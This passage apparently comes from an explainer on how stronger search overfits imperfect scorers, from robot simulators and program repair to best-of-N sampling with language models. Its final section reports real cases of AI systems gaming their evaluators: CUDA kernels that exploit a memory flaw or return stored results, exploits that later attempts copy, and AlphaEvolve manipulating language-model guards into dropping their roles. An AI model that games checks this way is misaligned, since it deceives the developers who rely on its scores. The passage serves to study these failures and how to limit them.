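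Birattari had seen a similar pattern in a task without robots. He tuned a search algorithm's settings on one instance of the quadratic assignment problem, which involves assigning facilities to locations at the lowest cost, and then tested the algorithm on a second instance. Beyond a certain amount of tuning, the cost kept falling on the first instance but began to rise on the second. Controllers designed in one simulator can also lose performance in another. A difference between the simulator and the real world is therefore enough to cause the loss, even if the real world is no more complex.

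Birattari and colleagues suggest adding some form of early stopping to robot design. For example, engineers could save the best network at several stages and try each one on the robots. Testing four networks, with ten four-minute trials each, would take less than three hours.

### Nine search methods and a random walk

*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested whether more advanced search methods produce controllers that transfer better. It compared nine ways of evolving neural networks, again with swarms of 20 e-pucks. EvoStick was the simplest. Others used CMA-ES, which adapts its mutations to the directions that have worked so far, or NEAT, which also evolves the connections in the network. Each method ran ten searches on each of five tasks, with a budget of 200,000 simulated runs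 per search, producing 450 networks in total.

The team also tested two other kinds of controller. One was an unoptimised random walk, in which a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on. The other kind came from Chocolate, a design method that combines six ready-made behaviours, such as "stop" or "move towards the light", with six conditions for switching between them, such as "the floor is black".

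| Controller | In the simulator | On the real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Nine kinds of evolved network | Clearly better than the random walk, and roughly equal to Chocolate | Large drop, to only marginally better than the random walk |
| Chocolate | Good | Smaller drop, and significantly better than all nine |
| Random walk | Poor | About the same as in the simulator |

The few differences between the nine methods in the simulator disappeared on the real robots, so choosing among them by simulated score would have brought no benefit. All nine used simulator noise and random starting conditions, but these standard precautions were not enough to make the differences carry over.

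The random walk is the unoptimised comparison described earlier. Its score hardly changed, which suggests that the simulator doesn't overrate robots in general and that most of the drop comes from optimisation. But a random walk tests the simulator only in the situations the robots happen to reach. Hasselmann and colleagues observed that real robots got stuck against each other and against the walls, while simulated robots slipped past. The simulator became less accurate as more robots crowded into the same area, and most of the tasks reward robots for gathering in one place. The physicists' model of carbon had a similar weakness.

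This study used a single budget of 200,000 runs, so it can't show whether shorter searches would have transferred better. In the overdesign experiment, that many runs would have covered 200 generations, and EvoStick's real-world performance fell after generation 64. The tasks were different, however.

Hasselmann and colleagues attribute Chocolate's success to its smaller design space. It can combine and adjust ready-made behaviours but can't produce finely tuned movements that work only in the simulator. MuZero's policy seemed to protect its search similarly, by keeping it close to familiar moves. Earlier experiments with related design methods, summarised by Birattari and colleagues, found that restricting the controllers lowered performance in simulation but raised it in reality. However, Chocolate also uses a different search algorithm and hand-written behaviours, so the comparison doesn't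 isolate the effect of the design space's size.

### Real trials during the search

The transfer tests described so far took place after the search had finished, but Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed a method that uses real trials to guide the search. As Hasselmann and colleagues describe it, the method models how performance differs between the simulator and reality, and updates this model with periodic runs on the robot. The search is then limited to controllers whose real performance the simulator is likely to predict correctly.

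The method's main drawback is that it needs access to the robot throughout the design process. The model of the differences can also be wrong, and a search might find a controller that is incorrectly predicted to be safe. But a trial of that controller on the robot would reveal the error and improve the model.

Training on real data does not by itself prevent exploitation. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes robots that learned to push, lift and fold objects. A neural network learned from the robots' recordings to predict what the camera would show after a sequence of movements. A planner then searched for the sequence whose predicted outcome came closest to a goal a person had chosen. The method worked for many tasks, including folding shorts and putting an apple on a plate. But Ibarz and colleagues report that the planner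 can exploit inaccuracies in the model and the reward function, which makes its performance inconsistent.

### Program repair and weak tests

When a search algorithm writes or repairs software, a test suite often serves as the simulator. Each test runs the program on some input and checks the output. The program's true value depends on whether it behaves correctly on every input, including those no test covers.

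GenProg repairs faulty programs with an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with a program that fails at least one test and makes variants by deleting statements or inserting statements copied from elsewhere in the same program. It scores the variants by the tests they pass and makes new variants from the best ones until a variant passes every test.

The collection by Lehman and colleagues includes two exploits found by GenProg. In the first, GenProg had to fix a program that sorts lists, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order. The repaired program returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In the second, the scoring program compared each variant's output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted those files, and the scoring program, with nothing left to compare, gave it a perfect score. Running either program on a new list, or on a machine with the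 files intact, would have exposed the fault immediately.

Most wrong repairs are less obvious, and a simple calculation shows how the search budget affects them. Suppose a faulty program has 1,000 possible patches. One is correct, and two others pass all the tests but are wrong. The search tries patches in random order and accepts the first one that passes.

| Patches tried | Chance of accepting the correct patch | Chance of accepting a wrong patch |
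|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 18% |
| 500 | 29% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 67% |

A larger budget produces more correct patches and more wrong ones, always two wrong ones for each correct one. If a wrong patch does more than half as much harm as a correct one does good, every extra trial therefore makes the expected result worse.

Another way to search more is to allow more kinds of patches. Suppose the search covers 100,000 patches, of which 200 pass the tests but are wrong and still only one is correct. A search with enough time to find a passing patch now accepts the correct one about 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent before. The larger set is useful mainly for bugs that no patch in the smaller set can fix.

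All 201 passing patches have the same score, so a programmer needs new tests or a careful reading of the code to tell them apart. If each new test independently catches a fifth of the remaining wrong patches, ten new tests leave about 21 of the 200 wrong patches. It takes 24 tests to give the correct patch an even chance of being accepted. Once the search uses these tests to select patches, the tests are no longer an independent check, so the programmer needs other tests to measure how often the accepted patches are correct.

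## Experiments that vary inference-time search with language models

Where GenProg makes largely random edits, a language model can write the candidates instead, and a developer can seek better results by having it write more. Experiments on such searches cost less than robot trials. Researchers can run the same search at many budgets, using problems with known answers to check every result.

### Early results from translation and school mathematics

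A neural translation program writes one word at a time. It gives every possible next word a probability and scores a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Beam search keeps the partial translations with the highest scores, and the beam's width is the number it keeps. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) found that beyond a certain width, wider beams made translations worse. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used an exact search that always finds the highest-scoring translation, and for many sentences that translation was empty.

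Longer translations tend to score lower because the program multiplies the probabilities of their words. If it gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 80 percent, the whole sentence scores 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 percent. If it also gives a 2 percent probability to stopping before the first word, the empty translation scores higher. A beam of four drops the empty translation immediately if four opening words are likelier than stopping, while a beam of fifty might keep it until the end. The narrow search worked better because it hid the score's bias toward short translations, which developers can reduce by averaging over the number of words.

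Wider beams can still reduce accuracy in newer models. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) ran beam search with eight open models on graduate-level science questions and problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. Six were reasoning models, trained to write out long working before answering. The accuracy of two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, dropped sharply once the beam was wider than 2. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy stayed level or declined.

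Agarwal and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's shorter solutions to the easier problems were right 95 percent of the time and its longer ones 72 percent, so a bias towards short text may not explain beam search's failure in this experiment. The best strategy for each type of model kept improving with a larger budget, so the failure was specific to beam search. Their beam search ranked text by the model's own probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how the same models would do with a separate verifier.

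In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a language model wrote many solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a verifier, a second network trained to recognise correct solutions, picked one. As the number of solutions grew, accuracy rose and then fell. Much as in the rare-bug calculation, the growing risk of including a wrong solution that the verifier overrated eventually outweighed the better chance of including a correct one.

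Developers have since built verifiers that grade individual steps, language models that write out their checks of solutions, and systems that run candidate programs. These evaluators make different errors, so more search stops helping at different budgets.

### Verifier-guided search against plain sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether a verifier helps when it guides the search at every step. Two small language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, generated solutions to school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. Two kinds of verifier scored the partial solutions. An outcome verifier estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a process verifier assesses whether its steps are correct.

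The team compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. A beam search with a sample size of 32 keeps 32 partial solutions after each step, and the model writes eight continuations of each.

With a sample size of 1, guided search usually did much better than repeated sampling. It led by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K with the process verifier. With a sample size of 32, it trailed on GSM8K by about 5 points with the process verifier and 10 with the outcome verifier. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points with the process verifier and about 20 with the outcome verifier. The table shows how the difference varied with difficulty for DeepSeekMath. For the last two rows, the team left problems of that level out of the training data.

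| MATH problems | Outcome verifier, sample size 1 | Outcome verifier, sample size 32 | Process verifier, sample size 1 | Process verifier, sample size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
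| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search loses mainly in relative terms. Its coverage kept rising as the sample size grew, but the coverage of repeated sampling rose faster. Suppose the model solves a problem in 10 percent of independent attempts. Repeated sampling then has a 10 percent chance of covering the problem with one attempt, 57 percent with eight and 97 percent with 32. Suppose also that a verifier has a 60 percent chance of steering guided search onto a correct path and otherwise discards every correct partial solution. Guided search then has a 60 percent chance of covering the problem, whether it finishes one solution or 32.

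The comparison also understates how much computation guided search uses. Guided search generates eight continuations for every partial solution it keeps, so it produces roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling with the same sample size.

In another test, Yu and colleagues kept eight partial solutions throughout and increased the number of continuations from which the verifier chose them. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. This is closer to an absolute loss from search, because nothing else changed.

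To find out why searches failed, the team examined every step of the failed searches that used the outcome verifier, with eight partial solutions and 64 candidates. They had the model complete each candidate several times and counted the candidate as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of failures, at some step the verifier discarded every valid candidate. In the rest, at some step the language model produced no valid candidate.

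These percentages probably overstate the verifier's errors slightly. On MATH, the team completed each candidate 16 times and counted it as valid if at least one completion succeeded. A partial solution with only a 5 percent chance of success has a 56 percent chance of counting as valid under this rule, even though discarding it might have been sensible.

Still, the verifier ranked candidates poorly. Instead of keeping its top eight, Yu and colleagues tried choosing eight at random, with better odds for higher scores. On MATH, this raised the share of steps at which at least one valid candidate survived by 2.8 to 6.1 percentage points, and the most random setting produced the largest gain. If scores lie between 0 and 1, like the labels used in training, that setting makes a candidate with a perfect score only about 10 percent likelier to survive than one with a score of 0, so the choice is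 nearly random. Random choices may have done better partly because they are more varied, and only one of the eight candidates had to be valid for a step to count as a success.

### Easy and hard questions

Snell and colleagues measured accuracy instead of coverage, so their program had to pick one final answer. They used Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH questions, with budgets of up to 256 answers per question.

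The team trained their first verifier on a public collection of graded GPT-4 solutions. Even best-of-N exploited it easily, probably because PaLM 2 writes differently from GPT-4. They then trained a verifier on PaLM 2's own solutions. They labeled each step automatically by having the model finish the solution from there many times and recording how often it got the right answer.

Beam search did much better than best-of-N with small budgets, but with large ones its advantage shrank, and it often did worse. Lookahead search, which simulates further steps before scoring the current one, generally did worst for the same budget. Some chosen solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others had only one or two steps. The verifier evidently gave these solutions high scores, and the stronger searches were better at finding them.

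The team also sorted the questions into five groups by how often PaLM 2 solved them without search. In the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget grew from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. In the next two groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest questions. Most answers to an easy question are already right, so search can add little and may still find a wrong answer that the verifier overrates. On harder questions, the model rarely finds the right path by itself, so even an imperfect verifier's guidance helps.

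This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that guided search fell furthest behind on hard problems. Much of the difference comes from how success is measured. If one of 32 independent solutions to a hard problem is correct, it counts fully towards coverage, but it counts towards best-of-N accuracy only if the verifier selects it. Repeated sampling therefore looks better when a reliable tool, such as a proof checker, can identify the correct answer.

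Snell and colleagues suggest choosing the search method according to the difficulty of the question. With 16 answers per question, this came close to the accuracy of best-of-N with 64. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to estimate difficulty, for which the team generated 2,048 answers to every question. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise found that the best way to use a computation budget depends on the language model, the process verifier and the difficulty of the question. With a well-chosen strategy, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH questions.

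### Resampling until the tests pass

A developer can have a language model generate programs until one passes the tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied how often such a program is wrong. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, each of which has an extended version with many more tests. They selected programs with the original tests, then used the extended ones to find false positives, which are programs that pass the original tests but are incorrect.

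The false positives were mostly ordinary mistakes, not attempts to tamper with the tests. One program, asked to return the positive numbers in a list, cut off their decimals but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs mishandled empty inputs or were too slow for large ones.

Weaker models produced false positives at a higher rate, which limits what resampling can achieve. Even with unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy can't exceed the share of its accepted programs that are correct. For several weaker models, that share was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling would let them match it.

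Stroebl and colleagues also describe a simple model of the process, using numbers measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They class 58 percent of the tasks as easy and the rest as hard. The language model solves easy tasks in 87 percent of attempts and hard tasks in 13 percent. The tests accept every correct program and reject 75 percent of the incorrect ones. An attempt at a hard task therefore has a 13 percent chance of producing a correct program, a 22 percent chance of a false positive and a 65 percent chance of failing the tests, in which case the language model tries again.

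The table shows this process. The last column gives the average value per task if a correct program counts as 1 point, a false positive as −1 and an unsolved task as 0.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program | False positive | No program accepted | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% | 0.44 |
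| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 0.43 |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 0.43 |

Raising the limit on attempts never lowers the share of correct programs, but that share can't exceed 71.6 percent. If a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, the best limit is two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the best limit is one, and if it does more than about five times as much, it is better not to use the language model at all.

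In the earlier program repair example, the ratio of correct to wrong patches stayed constant as the budget grew. Here a larger budget raises the proportion of wrong programs, because easy tasks soon get a passing program and need no more attempts. Before the first attempt, a task has a 42 percent chance of being hard. After one failure the chance is 83 percent, and after two it is 97 percent. Later attempts therefore go almost entirely to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right.

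In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models when the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct program. With smaller penalties, the best number varied widely. False positives increased quickly with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and the team found no explanation for the difference.

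Better tests help more than further attempts. If the tests in the example caught 95 percent of incorrect programs instead of 75 percent, the ceiling would rise from 72 to 89 percent.

### When best-of-N starts to decline

Best-of-N ranks the answers instead of accepting the first that passes, so its accuracy can fall as N grows, even when wrong answers carry no extra penalty. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe this as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

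Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above its mean. In a small sample, the means matter most, and correct answers usually win if their mean is higher. As n grows, the standard deviations matter more. If the scores of wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up at about

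n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If correct answers average 1 point with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4, n* is about 23. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000. The decline is therefore hard to predict from a small sample. The formula is also only a rough guide, and accuracy can start to fall before n*.

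In the first theoretical example, good and bad gaits had normally distributed errors of the same size, and a larger search never did worse. Here the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of correct answers, which is enough to make a larger search do worse.

Yano and colleagues tested the idea on an existing collection with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. They scored every answer with six reward models and simulated best-of-N by drawing smaller samples from each set of 10,000. Coverage rose quickly with the number of answers. When a reward model chose the answer, accuracy rose more slowly, levelled off or declined, depending on the combination. Correct answers scored higher on average, but with most of the reward models, the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which is the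 condition for accuracy to decline eventually as the number of answers grows.

The reward models were recent, but the answers came from older language models, such as Pythia 12B and Llama 3 8B. Newer models may make different kinds of mistakes.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a more general guarantee that doesn't assume bell curves. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall from a good strategy is at most on the order of

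C/N + ε√N,

leaving out constants and a logarithm. C measures how rare good answers are. If one answer in ten is good, C is 10. ε is the typical error of the reward model on ordinary answers (the square root of its mean squared error). The first part shrinks as the search finds good answers, and the second grows as it finds overrated ones. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 1.03 for N = 10, falls to 0.19 for N = 160 and is back at 1.0 for N = 10,000.

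Even a small average error can do this much harm. Suppose a reward model scores one answer in 2,500 too high by 0.5 and all others correctly. Its mean squared error is then 0.25/2,500, so ε is only 0.01. But a search through 2,500 answers has a 63 percent chance of including an overrated one, and choosing it can lower the true score by half a point. Huang and colleagues prove that for large N, there are problems on which best-of-N loses roughly as much as the second part of the formula allows. These are worst cases, and a particular reward model may do much better.

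### Limiting the decline

The simplest remedy is to choose N well, but the best N varies between questions and depends on quantities that the developer rarely knows. Yano and colleagues estimate the best N during the search. After at least 32 answers, their program fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers. The program stops once the number of answers reaches the estimated best N, provided the curve with the lower mean is wider.

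The reported results are for the reward model with which accuracy declined especially often. On the datasets where accuracy declined, stopping early gave higher accuracy than the full search and used far fewer answers. On those where accuracy kept rising, stopping early brought no improvement. The method can also fail if the reward model gives wrong answers a higher average score than correct ones, because it then treats the wrong answers as correct.

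*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called HedgeTune. According to Yano and colleagues' summary, HedgeTune uses validation data to set the search's parameters separately for each dataset. The validation data give the search outside information about the true value, as trial runs on a real robot would, but the method requires problems that resemble the new ones and have known answers.

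Huang and colleagues change the selection rule so that a larger N does less damage. Their method, called inference-time pessimism, gives each answer a weight of

(r̂ − λ)/β, or 0 if that is negative,

where r̂ is the answer's score and β sets how cautious the method is. The program chooses λ so that the weights average 1, and then picks answers at random in proportion to their weights. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1. Then λ is about 0.55, so the method never picks an answer that scores below 0.55. It picks a perfect-scoring answer about 4.5 times as often as the language model writes one, however many answers it generates.

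If an exploit with a perfect score turns up once in 10,000 answers, this method selects it about once in 2,200 searches, while best-of-10,000 would select it in about 63 percent of searches. Like a quantilizer, the method limits how much more likely any answer can become. Extra samples make the program's estimates more accurate but don't make it favor the highest scores more strongly.

Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed β, the expected result can't fall below a certain level as N grows. On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N first rose and then fell, while their method's accuracy kept rising or stayed level. But the ideal β depends on the reward model's error and on how rare good answers are, and the developer may not know either. A very cautious setting also gives up some of the benefit of a reliable reward model.

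### More samples with more checking

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, provide the strongest evidence against an early decline. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question and then check its own work. The method is as follows:

1. For every answer, ask the model many times whether the answer is correct (50 times in the scaling experiments).
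2. Average these verdicts to get a score.
3. If several answers score within 0.05 of the best, have the model compare them in pairs, and return the one that wins most often.

The table compares the number of correct answers from the method, from giving a single answer, and from taking the most common answer. LiveBench is a collection of tests of several skills.

| Method | AIME (15 questions) | MATH (500) | LiveBench mathematics (200) | LiveBench reasoning (140) |
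|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Most common of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Most common of 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Best-verified of 200 | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Accuracy was still rising at 200 answers, and it rose most when the number of answers and the number of checks both increased. Choosing the most common answer had stopped improving accuracy long before that point. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 answers gave the same wrong result and only one was right. The model gave the correct answer a score of 0.98 and the most common one at most 0.36.

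More answers give the verifier more chances to make a mistake, so Zhao and colleagues looked separately at questions for which at least one answer was correct. They expected accuracy on these to fall as the number of answers grew, but it rose. Their explanation, which they call implicit scaling, is that correct answers vary in quality, and a larger sample is more likely to include one with clear and complete reasoning, which the model can verify more easily.

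Repeated checking probably also helps by reducing random error. On the same AIME problem, 11 answers gave the highest-scoring wrong result, which scored 0.76. If each had a 76 percent chance of a favourable verdict, a single round of checks would approve about eight of them, and the correct answer would be hard to pick out. With 50 verdicts per answer, the random error in a score of 0.76 is about 0.06, small enough for the correct answer to stand out. Its lead would disappear if the model made the same mistake in every check.

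The improvement takes a lot of computation. Checking 200 answers 50 times each requires 10,000 verdicts per question, before any comparisons. The results in the table come from a single run, and AIME had only 15 questions. The larger differences on LiveBench are more reliable.

### Why more sampling helps in some experiments and hurts in others

Zhao and colleagues' verifier scores only finished answers, so a low score for one good answer does little harm if another good answer scores well. In step-by-step search, a verifier's mistake can remove every correct path early on. Yu and colleagues' verifiers were also small networks that gave each candidate one score, whereas Gemini could write out its reasoning and check the same answer repeatedly. Yu and colleagues note that larger verifiers or more training data might reduce the failures they found.

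The task determines what a verifier can detect. A wrong solution to a contest problem usually contains a faulty step that a careful reader may find. But as in the program-repair example, tests can't distinguish a correct program from a wrong one that also passes them, however many programs the model writes.

The experiments also cover different ranges of N. Zhao and colleagues stopped at 200 answers, while Yano and colleagues had 10,000 for each problem. Accuracy that rises up to 200 could still fall at larger N, especially since a modest change in the spread of scores can shift the N at which accuracy starts to fall by a factor of thousands.

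More recent experiments have mostly found gains, but over narrow ranges of search budget. *FineVerify* (2026) tested language models that search through documents to answer difficult questions. Its verifier breaks each question into smaller ones and checks every candidate answer against the evidence for each. Accuracy rose from 49.5 percent with one attempt to 67.5 percent with 12 and 70.0 percent with 16. A rival method, which gives a model all the candidates from the same attempts and has it write a final answer, stopped improving between 12 and 16 attempts.

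*StarOR* (2026) reports a test without a learned verifier. A language model writes programs that solve optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery plan. The selection rule runs all the programs and selects the result that most of the working ones produce. Accuracy rose from 12.5 percent with 2 programs to 20.3 percent with 8 and 24.9 percent with 32. The increase from 2 to 32 programs roughly doubled accuracy and required about sixteen times as much generated text.

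A single overrated program can't win such a vote, so a larger sample can't do harm in the usual way. But the vote fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. On the AIME problem where 124 of 200 samples gave the same wrong answer, more sampling would only have made that answer more certain to win.

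## Observed exploits of scoring programs by language-model systems

Most of the wrong programs that Stroebl and colleagues counted contained ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. Language models have also written programs that score well by exploiting the scorer, as one of GenProg's variants did by deleting the answer files. Several documented cases come from systems that use a language model in place of random mutation. The model rewrites earlier candidates, and an automatic scorer selects which candidates go into the next prompt.

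### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

A graphics processor carries out the operations of a neural network with small programs called kernels. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, described a system from the company Sakana AI that tries to write faster ones. It starts from an operation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and works as follows:

1. A language model translates the operation into a kernel. It receives error messages and tries again until the kernel's output matches PyTorch's.
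2. Several language models propose four new versions per generation. Their prompts contain up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest.
3. The system checks and times the new versions, then returns to step 2.

In February 2025 the team reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a public benchmark. The median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52 times, and some operations had speed-ups of 50 times or more.

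Outside analysts could not verify the performance gains that Sakana AI claimed for its "AI CUDA Engineer". Within days the company conceded, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system had sometimes escaped the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluation code. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a similar trick among the common ones, in which a kernel that computes nothing can pass because of how the evaluation code reuses memory.

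Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a revised system on 200 of the tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when the team excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. These figures do not correct the earlier 1.52, because the system, the tasks and the type of average all differ.

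A few fake speed-ups can distort a mean. If 193 tasks have a real speed-up of 1.49 and seven have a fake one of 50, the mean over all 200 is about 3.2, while the median hardly changes.

The prompts in step 2 can also spread an exploit. A kernel that skips the work and still passes the check looks like the fastest correct kernel, so the system shows it to the language models as the best example to build on. Lange and colleagues found that speed-ups rose with more tries, but on tasks with loopholes, part of such a rise can come from exploits rather than faster code. We can't tell from the speed-ups alone whether the models found the memory exploit by chance or worked it out from the task.

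### Exploits that later attempts copy

A 2026 paper on the same benchmark counted exploits attempt by attempt. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) tested agents based on three OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Each agent had 40 attempts at each of 59 problems, or 2,360 attempts in all. Afterwards the researchers looked for exploits with three checks:

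- They estimated the shortest time in which the processor could physically do the calculation, and flagged kernels that ran more than 10 percent faster than that.
- A language model compared the code with the original operation and flagged kernels that skipped steps, returned stored results or fitted the benchmark's particular inputs.
- A separate program flagged attempts that only called existing library functions. Their results were valid, but the task was to write a new kernel.

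One GPT-5.2 agent's average speed-up was 5.34 times with the flagged attempts included and 2.85 times without them. Most exploits did not exceed the physical limit on speed, so a check only for impossible speeds would have missed them.

Once one attempt at a problem contained an exploit, later attempts tended to copy it. The number of flagged attempts is therefore a poor measure of how often a model discovers an exploit. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of discovering one, and every later attempt at that problem copies it. After 40 attempts per problem, 55 percent of problems would have an exploit, and 32 percent of all attempts would contain one. After ten attempts per problem, 10 percent of all attempts would contain one. A larger budget raises the share of attempts that contain an exploit as well as their number, even though the model's chance of discovering one stays the same.

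Copying also makes the results of a single run unreliable. The researchers repeated the GPT-5-mini runs with instructions not to game the benchmark. Flagged exploits rose from 50 to 95 for one agent and fell from 35 to 19 for another. One early discovery can add 39 copies, so these changes might come from a few problems. Even so, the instruction did not reliably prevent exploits.

The paper reports that more capable models game more. Its best evidence is that kernels that ignore their input and return a stored result drew between 104 and 139 flags for each GPT-5.2 agent but were rare with the weaker models. The researchers attribute this to the sophisticated reasoning needed to build a stored result that passes the check. Skipped steps, by contrast, turned up with every model. The paper also compares total rejected attempts, with 306 for a GPT-5.2 agent and 113 for a GPT-5-mini agent. This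 is weaker evidence because the two agents had different tools, and the paper elsewhere lists 113 as the smaller model's count of attempts that only called library functions.

### Loopholes in mathematical searches

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite programs, which an evaluator then scores. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. It improved on the best known result for several of them, but the team also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the problem setup.

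Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked only certain points for a condition that must hold everywhere. For example, a problem might require a function that is never negative. If the evaluator checks only the multiples of 1/1,000, the function cos(2,000πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of them, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

AlphaEvolve can find such gaps even when the language model has not identified them. In AlphaEvolve's usual mode, the model writes a search program, which has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can. Georgiev and colleagues note that one slow request to the model can set off a search through millions of candidates. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from its language models, whereas its predecessor FunSearch used millions. But this count excludes the candidates tried by the search programs, which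 make up most of the search.

In two side experiments, the evolved programs could question other language models, and exploits arose in a different way in each. In a guessing game, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could pay to question an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function and was told not to reveal it. At first the evolved programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later, the search found a way of asking that sometimes made the oracle state the function, and the best programs then competed on how quickly they could make it do so. The team removed this leak by restricting the oracle to "yes" and "no", but its answers were still often wrong.

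The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards, one of whom always lies, and three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. It averaged only $83, because cheap language models played the guards and made mistakes on the convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then wrote in its reasoning that the guards were language models, and proposed attacking the simulation instead of solving the puzzle. After several attempts at manipulation, it scored the full $110 with a question that told the guards to drop their roles.

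The evaluator had ranked the two solutions in the wrong order. The first strategy solves the puzzle as stated, but the second does not, because a guard who always lied would ignore an instruction to tell the truth. The language model explicitly identified this flaw, but only after a correct strategy had scored badly in the search, so some search budget was necessary even here.

Georgiev and colleagues closed several loopholes with evaluators that, if correctly written, can underrate a candidate but never overrate it. One problem asks for the largest solid that fits through a corridor with two turns. Their program counted only the parts of the solid that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout, which gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, compared with their best estimate of 1.84. With such an evaluator, a larger search has no overrated candidates to select.

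### Stumbling on a flaw or recognising it

The theory of the rare bug assumed that the search proceeded without information about where the bug was. A language model that can read the scoring code, or that was trained on many similar benchmarks, may write an exploit deliberately. The table shows how this changes the chance that at least one of N independent candidates is an exploit.

| How often a candidate contains the exploit | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 1,000 |
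|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (blind mutation) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 3 in 10 (the model often sees the flaw) | 30% | 97% | almost 100% |
| Always on 30% of tasks, never on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

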